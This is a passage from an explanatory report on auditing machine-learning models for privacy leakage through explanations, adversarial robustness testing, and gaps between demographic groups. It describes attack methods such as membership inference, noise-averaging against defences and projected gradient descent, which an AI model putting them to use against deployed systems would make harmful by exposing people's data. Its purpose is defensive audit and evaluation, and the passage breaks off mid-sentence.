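Shokri and colleagues' attack on gradient explanations worked on shopping records and on records of hospital stays in Texas, but did no better than guessing on the census and diabetes data. Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns, explains much of the difference. The Texas model was right on 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones, whereas the census model scored 85% on both. Comparing a model's accuracy on training records and new ones is a quick first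 check for leakage, though a model with a small gap can still expose unusual individuals. Adversarial training can also increase leakage.

A result near chance applies only to the attack the tester tried. In 2019 the explanation methods LIME and SmoothGrad appeared safe because Shokri's attack failed on both. In 2026 *DeepLeak*, by Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, reported true-positive rates of over 10% for each method, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on a dataset of small photographs.

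Those figures may be too high. When Ben Hmida and colleagues prepared their attack in the usual way, with members and non-members from the same distribution, it scored between 0.07% and 0.52% on seven explanation methods. The scores rose to between 0.95% and 10.38% when they prepared it with non-members from a different distribution. Some of that gain may come from telling two kinds of image apart rather than from detecting membership. The researchers also reported the best of 20 runs, which is reasonable for a worst-case audit but does not show what a typical attacker would achieve.

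The clearest evidence that explanations add to the risk comes from comparing attacks with and without them. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on recordings of brain activity, in which counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%.

### What a rate of 5.13% means for the people flagged

A true-positive rate does not say how likely a flagged person is to be in the training data. That also depends on how many of the people the attacker checks are members. With M members and N non-members:

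share of flagged people who are members = (M × TPR) / (M × TPR + N × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For the home credit result, these are 5.13% and 1%.

| People the attacker checks | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members and 1,000 others | 51.3 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000 members and 99,000 others | 51.3 | 990 | 5% |

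Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, so their results can resemble those in the first row. An attacker who has a short list of likely customers may be in a similar position. Someone checking a whole city can expect the results in the second row, where about 95% of the people flagged are non-members. The attack still raises the chance of finding a member from 1% to 5%, which might be enough for a fraudster sending fake letters from the bank. It can also harm the 990 people flagged by mistake, for example if an employer decides that they are in debt.

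A lower false-positive rate can help an attacker more than a higher true-positive rate. In one set of tests, the attack by Liu and colleagues found at most 3.7% of members, but its false-positive rate was only 0.1%. In a population of 100,000 with 1,000 members, an attack with those rates would flag 37 members and 99 non-members, so 27% of the people flagged would be members.

### Noise and coarser explanations

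The simplest remedy is to make the explanation less precise. Ben Hmida and colleagues limited extreme scores, set small ones to zero and added random noise. For methods with adjustable settings, they also searched for settings that leaked less. For example, LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) can score a few large patches of an image instead of many small ones. On photographs of traffic signs, such changes cut the attack's true-positive rate for LIME from 21.52% to 0.13%. They report that leakage fell by 46.5–95% across all 15 methods tested, while explanation quality fell by no more than 3.3% on average.

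That loss in quality is probably an underestimate. The researchers measured quality only by stability, and a stable explanation can still be useless. For simple gradient maps of the traffic signs, their quality measure improved by 91.2% after the changes, and they attribute such improvements to the added noise. They rejected a measure closer to faithfulness because its values varied too widely between methods. A hospital that adopted these settings would still need to run a deletion test and check whether doctors can find a small cloudy area on a map made of large patches.

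Testers should also try adaptive attacks on the noise. If a system adds fresh noise to each response, an attacker who requests the same explanation 100 times and averages the results can reduce the noise to about a tenth. Storing the first noisy explanation and returning it every time prevents this attack.

Explanations can reveal which records were in the training data even when the predictions are protected. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that disguises the model's confidence but leaves the explanations unchanged. Their attack still ranked a training-set member above a non-member about 87–89% of the time.

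### Limits on access

A company can cap the number of explanations per user and look for suspicious patterns of requests. This slows copying, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and an attack that needs few counterfactuals may look like ordinary use. Caps don't protect against stolen reports, so the company also needs ordinary data security, such as encryption, restricted access and a date for deleting old reports.

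Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. An applicant may need the main reasons for a refusal and a realistic way to change the outcome, while an auditor may need exact scores. However, applicants who receive less detail are less likely to spot an error in their records.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has only a limited effect on what a system releases. The system adds carefully chosen randomness, so that an observer cannot be sure whether the record was there. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs S:

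Pr(output in S, using D) ≤ e^b × Pr(output in S, using D′)

Here b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. Researchers usually write it as ε, which is also the symbol for the unrelated perturbation budget in robustness tests.

The guarantee limits every attack, including ones not yet invented. If "output in S" means the attacker flags a person, the true-positive rate is at most e^b times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a budget of 0.5 caps the true-positive rate at 1.65%, and a budget of 1 caps it at 2.72%. Any budget of 1.6 or less would have ruled out the 5.13% result. A budget of 10 would guarantee nothing useful at that false-positive rate, because the cap would be far above 100%.

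Developers can apply differential privacy during training, and the privacy guarantee then also covers explanations computed from the model alone. The next table shows how much differential privacy reduced accuracy in experiments from *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) and *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (Huang, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023).

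| Task | No privacy | Budget 10 | Budget 2 | Budget 1 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Patel and colleagues) | 83.6% | 81% | 74% | – | 52% |
| Facial expressions (Patel and colleagues) | 84.3% | 80% | 62% | – | 51% |
| Home credit (Huang and colleagues) | 85.1% | – | – | 56.5% | 52.5% |

With the strongest protection, the film and credit models did little better than random guessing. The credit model was trained on only 5,000 records, and protection tends to reduce accuracy less when there is more data, because each record matters less.

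Private training also makes explanations worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites research by Saifullah and colleagues that found severe losses of explanation fidelity across many kinds of model and data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations from private and ordinary models were largely uncorrelated. In *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026), privacy changed the order of the most important features in every tree-based model tested. Private training produces a different model, so a different explanation may still be faithful. But when Patel and colleagues examined their most private model of facial expressions, the important pixels were scattered at random over the face.

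Huang and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and adding noise to its predicted probability before calculating the counterfactual. The model kept its accuracy, and the attacks' accuracy fell to about chance. But with a privacy budget of 0.5, the noise is larger than the range from 0 to 1 about 61% of the time. An applicant might be told that a small rise in income would be enough for approval when it would not.

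Some explanation methods consult a set of reference records for each new explanation, and those records also need protection. Each explanation then uses part of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, 100 explanations at 0.1 each use 10. Patel and colleagues used less of the budget by reusing earlier explanations for similar people. They measured the loss in quality as how much worse a private explanation matched the model's nearby outputs than the best simple formula did. Cutting the budget per explanation from 0.1 to 0.01 made this loss about 6 times larger for film reviews and 22 times larger for census records.

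When a system explains a decision about someone, private training does not protect that person, because their record is usually not in the training data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that adding randomness to the explanation itself can protect them, but the explanation then changes each time the system generates it. As a result, a refused applicant who asked for an explanation twice could get two different reasons.

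### Worse explanations or more exposure for small groups

Explanations that cite training examples reveal unusual records more often, because these records tend to influence the model strongly. When Shokri and colleagues listed the single most influential record for each decision in the hospital data, 33% of all training patients appeared in their own explanations, compared with 61% of children under 10. With five records per decision, the shares rose to 63% and 100%. Children under 10 made up 0.2% of the data, or about four in each training set of 2,000, so their percentages are uncertain.

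A small group can be less exposed than average. In the census data, with five records listed, the rate was 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 21% overall, but 16% for Black people, who made up 10% of the data. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the model could generalise more easily about Black people because fewer of them had high incomes in this data. Their lower rate may therefore mean that the model relied on race or on features associated with it.

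Protecting an exposed group can leave its members with worse explanations. Patel and colleagues found that explaining records from sparse regions of the data, where few people are similar, used more privacy budget than explaining records from dense regions. If a hospital gives every patient the same budget, patients with unusual conditions are likely to get the least accurate explanations. To make their explanations as accurate as everyone else's, the hospital has to accept weaker privacy for them.

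No setting removes this conflict, but a hospital can avoid the worst case by never showing real training records as examples. It could instead use invented patients, or real ones who have agreed. For decisions about small groups, it can also use simpler models if they are accurate enough, since a model that doesn't memorise individuals has less to leak. Leakage tests should report small groups separately, because an average over all patients would hide the results for the four children.

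### Personal data in the hands of auditors

An audit that tests explanations for leaks can itself leak private data, because the auditor may ask for thousands of reports about real applicants or patients. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data protection law applies to personal data in testing as well as in training. Removing names from the reports is not enough, since Luo's attack recovers a customer's details from the scores alone. The model may need similar care, because leakage makes it much more likely that a model itself counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to *Explanations Leak* (2026).

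A membership test also produces sensitive new files. The tester needs a list of who is in the training data, and the attack ranks those people by how easy they are to identify. Anyone who stole both files would learn who is in the data without running the attack.

The safest arrangement is for the auditor to choose the attack and the records, run the test on the developer's computers, and take away only the totals. The auditor should be able to inspect the code and rerun a random sample, because otherwise the developer could alter the results. If reports must leave the developer's premises, the auditor should take as few as the test needs, encrypt them, record who opens them and delete them on an agreed date. Published totals can also reveal information about individuals. If the result for a group of four children is 100%, anyone who knows one of them can infer that the attack worked on that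 child.

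## Measuring robustness to adversarial attack

A robustness test of an image classifier usually has five steps:

1. State the threat model, including whether the attacker can see inside the model and whether any wrong answer will do.
2. Set the perturbation budget, ε.
3. Attack every test image that the model classifies correctly, staying within the budget.
4. Check that the attack worked properly and that running it for longer would not change more answers.
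5. Report robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy, with the attack's settings.

The score is:

robust accuracy = (images classified correctly before and after every attack tried) / (all images tested)

An image counts against the model if the model misclassifies it without an attack or if at least one of several attacks succeeds on it. The documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example in which a model classified 46 of 50 photographs correctly before any attack. One attack changed the answer on 19 of the 46, and a second changed it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. Under a simpler attack, the model had classified 58% of the same photographs correctly.

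The same model scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, even though the attacks there are stronger. With only 50 images, chance can move the result by about 14 percentage points either way. Leaderboard entries for this photo collection, CIFAR-10, use 10,000 images.

### What the budget allows

Suppose a linear model computes the score 2a − b and approves an input when the score is positive. An input with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 scores 0.5. If the attack budget allows each feature to change by up to ε, the attacker can lower a to reduce the score by 2ε and raise b to reduce it by another ε. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.5 − 3ε, so the decision can flip once ε reaches 1/6, or about 0.167.

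If the budget instead limits the total size of the two changes, the attacker does best by changing only a. The score then falls by only 2ε, and the decision can't flip until ε exceeds 0.25. A budget of 0.2 is enough under the per-feature limit but not under the limit on the total, so a report that gives ε without saying which limit applies is incomplete. Researchers write the per-feature limit as ℓ∞ and the limit on the total as ℓ1. They also use ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and ℓ0, the number of features changed.

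Image classifiers are vulnerable to attacks under the per-feature rule because images have so many features. Even a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear model's weights had an average size of 0.02, changing every number by 8/255 could move its score by about 1.9.

RobustBench sets the attack budget at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call such single values arbitrary and recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets. A model that does better than another at the standard budget may do worse at a larger one. When they moved away from the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. When they changed the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all 10 models moved at least two places.

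### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The gradient indicates whether raising or lowering each pixel would make the output worse.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
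4. Bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, each round computes:

next image = P(current image + α × sign of the gradient)

where α is the step size and P is the projection.

This example attacks the linear model with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, starting from the original input for simplicity. Each step lowers a by 0.05 and raises b by 0.05, so the score falls by 0.15. Over four steps, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 and finally −0.10, which flips the decision. A fifth step would exceed the budget, so the projection undoes it.

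The best direction for an attack on a neural network changes from step to step, and an attempt can get stuck, so testers restart the attack from several random points and count the model as fooled on an image if any attempt succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps and three starting points on small pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the last step, which suggests that the attack had converged. But the loss curves looked similar for models with quite different robust accuracy, so a flat curve only shows that this attack has stopped making progress.

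Carlini suggests at least 1,000 steps as a safe starting point in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, because any realistic attacker who can compute 100 steps can also compute 1,000. Twenty steps may well have been enough for Durgule's small network. A tester can check by rerunning the attack on a few hundred images with ten times as many steps. If robust accuracy drops, the original attack was too short.

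### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

Some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the developer of the linear model rounds a and b to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change in either feature then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model looks robust, but the attack found above, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, still gives a score of −0.10. An attacker can find this attack by computing the gradient without the rounding.

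Published defences have often had this flaw. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, found that seven relied on obscured gradients, and got around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen of the 2018–2020 defences they tested, using attacks adapted to each one.

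Weak attack settings can also make a model look more robust than it is. One model on RobustBench had 18.50% accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attacks. When testers ran two of those attacks with extra restarts, 30 in one case, its accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Sometimes a robustness test misleads because of how the attack was coded. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks against nine neural networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. One version of an improved PGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the same attack in another code library scored 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Some attacks crashed or mishandled the numbering of the labels. An auditor who picked the weaker version would have made every model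 look more robust, and the people who later relied on those models would have borne the risk.

An attack can also fail because its goal does not fit the defence. Some defences add "dummy" classes to the model's outputs so that attacked images can be assigned to them without harm. A standard attack tries to make any class other than the correct one score highest. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that such an attack pushes images towards the dummy class, which is the easiest to reach, and misses changes that would do real damage. The test then greatly overstates the defence's robustness.

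A few checks catch many of these failures. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. An attack that leaves accuracy well above chance with that much freedom to change pixels is broken. Another check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds where PGD fails, the model's gradients are probably masked.

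### The 2019 checklist and AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues collected common mistakes in a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). It calls for adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack and evidence that the attacks have converged. It also warns that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following them blindly will probably backfire. A footnote shows why developers should publish their code, reporting that the researchers who examined the nine defences from 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

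In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which turns much of this advice into a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes two of them as versions of PGD that use different measures of success and check their own convergence. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and got lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

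AutoAttack made results comparable, but it also let developers design defences against a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by their lowest known score. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse has the highest score under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to its defence cut its score to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial examples made on a closely related model.

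### What studies from 2025 and 2026 found

Scionis and colleagues tested whether a better set of attacks could replace AutoAttack. They chose combinations of attacks using 17 models and tried them on 13 others. Their largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 under the ℓ1 rule, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The margins under ℓ∞ were tiny. AutoAttack was already 98.3–99.7% as effective on those 13 models as the best result from their whole pool of attacks. AutoAttack remains a good default for ordinary models under the ℓ∞ rule but is less reliable under the other rules. Nobody knows how much an attack outside the pool would add.

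Unusual defences are a bigger problem. Talluri describes research by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans each input before it reaches the classifier. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed when testers computed the gradients correctly and accounted properly for the generator's randomness. Li and colleagues found that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients at some settings. In another study that Talluri cites, a new attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

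RobustBench avoids part of this problem by generally accepting only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. A company whose product doesn't meet these conditions can't assume that AutoAttack will give a reliable result. It needs testers who know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it.

### Certified lower bounds

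Testing with attacks can overstate robustness but can't understate it, because a successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, while a failed one doesn't rule it out. A certified bound proves that no allowed change can flip the decision. For the linear model with ε = 0.1, a and b must both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the score is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. No attack within that budget, known or unknown, can flip the decision.

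Software can do a similar calculation for a neural network by working out the range of values each layer can produce. These ranges often grow too wide because the software assumes that all the values can reach their extremes at once, so it may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. The share of images it proves safe is therefore a lower bound on robustness, and the share that withstand an attack is an upper bound.

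For one model on RobustBench, the developers proved that 32.24% of images were safe, and 32.64% survived AutoAttack. The true share of safe images must be between these figures, which differ by about 40 images in 10,000. But this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most models near the top of the leaderboard have much better scores but no such proof. Certification software can also be wrong. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs, so auditors should test the software on cases where they already know that an attack succeeds.

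### The leaders on RobustBench

The table shows the leading model on each of three collections of photographs under the ℓ∞ rule. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of 10. The last column gives the highest ordinary accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found for any classifier on the same collection, whether or not it resists attack.

| Collection | Budget | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any classifier |
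|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 91.00% |

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Bunzel notes that RobustBench has no model newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or developers may have stopped submitting models, so a buyer should also look for newer results elsewhere.

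### The cost in ordinary accuracy

How much accuracy the CIFAR-10 leader loses on unaltered photographs depends on which model it is compared with. It scores 1.1 points lower than a conventionally trained model in RobustBench, which scores 94.78% on those photographs and 0% under attack. It scores 5.8 points lower than the best classifier in the table and makes more than 12 times as many mistakes.

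Bunzel compared 186 robust models with conventional classifiers. On average, the robust models scored 7.7 to 29.5 points below the best conventional classifier, depending on the collection and budget. Part of this gap exists because robust models often use older or weaker designs. Between models of identical design, the average gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The figures for conventional models come from published papers and code collections, which may have used different training methods. One robust model seemed to beat its conventional counterpart by 21 points until Bunzel corrected the counterpart's score.

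If a fraction q of inputs are attacked, overall accuracy is:

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy

With this formula, the CIFAR-10 leader beats the conventional model on RobustBench only if more than about 1.5% of images are attacked. Against the best classifier in the table, the threshold is about 7%, assuming this classifier fails under every attack. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but for a face recognition system that guards a building, one successful attack might matter more than a thousand employees having to try again.

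Where attacks are rare, ordinary users receive nearly all of the extra wrong outputs from a robust model, and they may not be the people who benefit from its robustness. For example, an insurer that requires hospitals to use a robust X-ray classifier protects itself against fraudulent claims, while honest patients receive the extra errors. These errors may also affect some groups more than others.

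### Is the cost unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent and would remain even with better training. Other researchers reply that much of it comes from limited data or poor methods. The leaderboard results partly support them. An early adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 87.14% on unaltered photographs and 44.04% under attack. The current leader, whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data, scores much higher on both measures.

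Comparing models from the same research project better shows the effect of extra training data. Cui and colleagues trained a model that scored 85.31% on unaltered photographs and 57.09% under attack. They also trained a slightly smaller model with 20 million extra synthetic images, which scored 92.16% and 67.73%. Other settings may have differed too, but a smaller model seems unlikely to have improved so much on both measures without the extra data.

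Combining models can also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust classifier and a conventional one, scores 83.08% on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs and 41.80% under attack. Its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower than the top-ranked model's, but its ordinary accuracy is 7.9 points higher. By the formula above, the top-ranked model would be the better choice only if more than about 90% of images were attacked.

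These results show that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable, though some of it may be unavoidable. On CIFAR-100, the leading robust classifier is still 21 points behind the best conventional one, despite training on 50 million synthetic images. Hospitals may also be unable to produce convincing synthetic data for rare diseases, and patients with those diseases would then continue to be affected more by the lost accuracy.

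### Are pixel changes the attacks people face?

A pixel budget describes an attacker who can edit a digital file but wants the edit to go unnoticed. That may fit someone submitting an altered X-ray to an insurer. It fits less well when the attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, photographs a forged document at an angle or rewrites malicious software to slip past a detector. People mostly attack chatbots by rewording their requests. Attackers who don't care whether anyone notices have no reason to keep their changes within a budget such as 8/255.

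Training against one kind of attack may give little protection against others. Talluri describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

Robustness to pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to ordinary conditions. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a conventional classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog was an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the 15 or so kinds of noise, blur and weather in the same image collection. But a good average can hide poor accuracy in a condition that matters for safety, such as fog for a car.

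*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether the pixel test is a good measure of robustness. The best argument for the test is that it sets a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails under small changes will fail against that attacker too. A low score can therefore rule out a system whose input files someone could edit. Because a high score is not enough to approve a system, the tester should also list the attacks that people could realistically carry out against it, and try the most likely and most harmful ones.

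## Comparing explanation quality and robustness across groups

An average test result can improve while a system gets worse for some of the people it affects. Suppose a developer tests a face recognition system by attacking it using photographs of 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, then retrains the system and repeats the test.

| Robust accuracy | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
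|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| After retraining | 70% | 35% | 66.5% |

The overall figure rises by 8.5 percentage points, but group B's result falls and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 35 points. Because group A makes up 90% of the test, each point it gains can offset a nine-point loss for group B.

Small groups also give uncertain results. At 40% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error for 100 people is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 10 points either way. Chance can't plausibly explain the original 20-point gap, but it might explain group B's drop from 40% to 35%. If the developer tested the same 100 people both times, it helps to count how many individual results changed. Five losses and no gains would be better evidence of real harm than 20 losses and 15 gains, although both give a five-point drop. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require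 about 1,000 people from group B.

### Fidelity gaps

Averages can hide poor explanations in the same way. A stand-in model may match the real model well overall but much less well for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of this:

- The largest gap from the average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group.
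- The mean gap between groups is the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over every possible pair.

For example, if three groups of equal size have fidelities of 95%, 90% and 70%, the overall fidelity is 85% and the largest gap from it is 15 points. Pairs of groups differ by 5, 20 and 25 points, so the mean gap between groups is 16.7 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on four datasets without the group labels, then used four methods to explain the models. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for a neural network explained with LIME.

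| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Largest gap from the average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex (2 groups) | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex (2 groups) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case. An auditor who checked only that figure would have missed how poorly the explanations worked for one racial group of law students.

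It helps to report both measures because a large group pulls the average towards its own result, which makes its shortfall look small. With two groups, the largest gap from the average equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the records. In the income data, the largest gap from the average is 6.9, a third of the 20.6 difference between the groups. Women make up about a third of these records, so men were the badly served group.

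The gaps were much smaller when LIME explained logistic regression, a simpler model that LIME's formulas can match more easily. Neither measure exceeded 2.4 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as developers often do to make explanations easier to read.

A stand-in can have equal fidelity for two groups and still hide discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The stand-in wrongly refuses 10% of group A and wrongly approves 10% of group B. Its fidelity is 90% for both groups, but it approves 40% of each, so the 20-point gap disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in the approval gap depends on each group's average signed error, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. An auditor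 looking for discrimination should compare those errors or, better, count the real model's decisions.

The researchers had mixed success in closing the gaps. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's formulas got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1–2 points sometimes remained. Balancing the groups in the data used to build a decision-tree stand-in helped little. Making the law school model itself fairer cut the tree's mean fidelity gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the tree ranked students by the model's output rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

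To estimate the possible harm, the study simulated an admissions officer who sees the model's prediction and an explanation. In the simulation, unequal explanations led to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. No real officers took part, and the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from research on a different task, so the number is only a rough estimate.

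### Gaps in other properties of explanations

Explanations can differ between groups in more than fidelity. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six explanation methods on records about credit, student performance and reoffending. To measure what they call fidelity, they added random noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and recorded how much the model's output changed, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. They also measured stability, how many features a method marks as important, and whether it gives the same explanation when run twice.

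Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant gap between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight. Gaps appeared in 11 of 36 comparisons for the noise test, 11 of 36 for the number of features, 5 for stability and 1 for repeatability. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, had gaps in a third of its comparisons, compared with 3.7% for MAPLE, another method. Half of the combinations of data, model and method that had any gap had it in only one property, so a tester can't check one property and assume the others are fine.

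These results are better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are. Each comparison used only five averages per group, taken from five random splits of the same records. Such splits share most of their data, so a gap that appeared in all five might not appear in new records. A difference in the number of features may also be harmless, because the model may really use more information for one group.

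Dai and colleagues give an example of how a gap in explanation quality could harm patients. A model relies on irrelevant details, such as the hospital's name. Its explanations for men reveal this, but its explanations for women wrongly cite fever and heart rate. Doctors then overrule the model's mistakes for men and accept them for women. The example assumes that doctors notice when an explanation reveals a bad reason, but the Michigan experiment with biased pneumonia models suggests they often don't. The gap may therefore do less harm than the example implies, because accurate explanations would protect men less than expected.

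### Causes of unequal explanations

An obvious possible cause of worse explanations for one group is a shortage of data about that group. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this and three other possible causes with 20,000 simulated records, using LIME to explain neural networks and logistic regression. The table shows the largest mean fidelity gap that each cause produced.

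| Cause | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.63 |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.52 |
| One group has few training records | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The top row describes what statisticians call concept shift. For instance, working longer hours might raise one group's chance of a high income much more than another's. A neural network can learn such a pattern, but LIME's simple formula may not capture it.

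The gap also depended on whether the model received the group label. With the strongest concept shift, the gap was 5.92 points for one version of the neural network and 27.63 for the other. Including the label generally reduced the gap when group membership affected the outcome and increased it when it did not.

The ranking of causes partly reflects how severe the researchers made each problem in their simulation. But in real income records, they still found a gap after training on equal numbers of men and women. A developer who finds a gap should therefore check whether the features mean the same thing in each group before paying to collect more records, which might not help and would expose more people's data.

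### Distance from the decision boundary

A model can classify two groups equally well and still be easier to attack on one of them. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) call this robustness bias. It occurs when members of one group lie closer to the decision boundary than other people, so smaller changes flip their results. In their illustration, a classifier gets every example right, but an attacker limited to changes of a fixed size can flip the results of 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a different, equally accurate boundary, the attacker can flip 30% of each group.

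To measure the bias, they take the share of a group that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than a chosen distance from the boundary. This is the group's robust accuracy when the budget equals that distance. They plot it for all distances and compare the areas under the curves:

robustness bias = (area for the group − area for everyone else) / area for everyone else

If the areas are 0.3 for the group and 0.5 for everyone else, the result is −0.4, so the group is 40% less robust by this measure. Because the measure uses the whole curve, the result does not depend on one arbitrary budget.

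The exact distance is easy to calculate for a linear model but impractical for a large neural network, so the researchers used attacks to find an upper bound and a certified method to find a lower bound. Two attacks agreed on the direction of the bias in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%). In a simple model, each attack agreed with the exact distances on the direction 83% of the time, and the certified method did so 67% of the time. Most of the groups in these checks were classes of objects and animals, so the rates may differ for groups of people.

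Nanda and colleagues also tested networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. With the certified method, faces labelled Black were less robust than others in every network, and faces labelled Asian were more robust. Other gaps varied between networks. Several networks first trained on a large collection of everyday photographs showed biases after one pass through the face data, so a developer can inherit a gap from a model trained for another purpose. The researchers used age estimation only to illustrate the problem and consider the task flawed.

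### How robustness and fairness can conflict

Adversarial training can widen group gaps, and fairness corrections can make a model easier to attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain both effects with a system that scores each person and outputs "yes" above a threshold. Suppose one group's scores cluster around −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the right answer for all of them is "no". The other group's scores are more spread out, around +1 with a standard deviation of 2, and the right answer is "yes". The groups are the same size, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.3. Their formulas then give these error rates:

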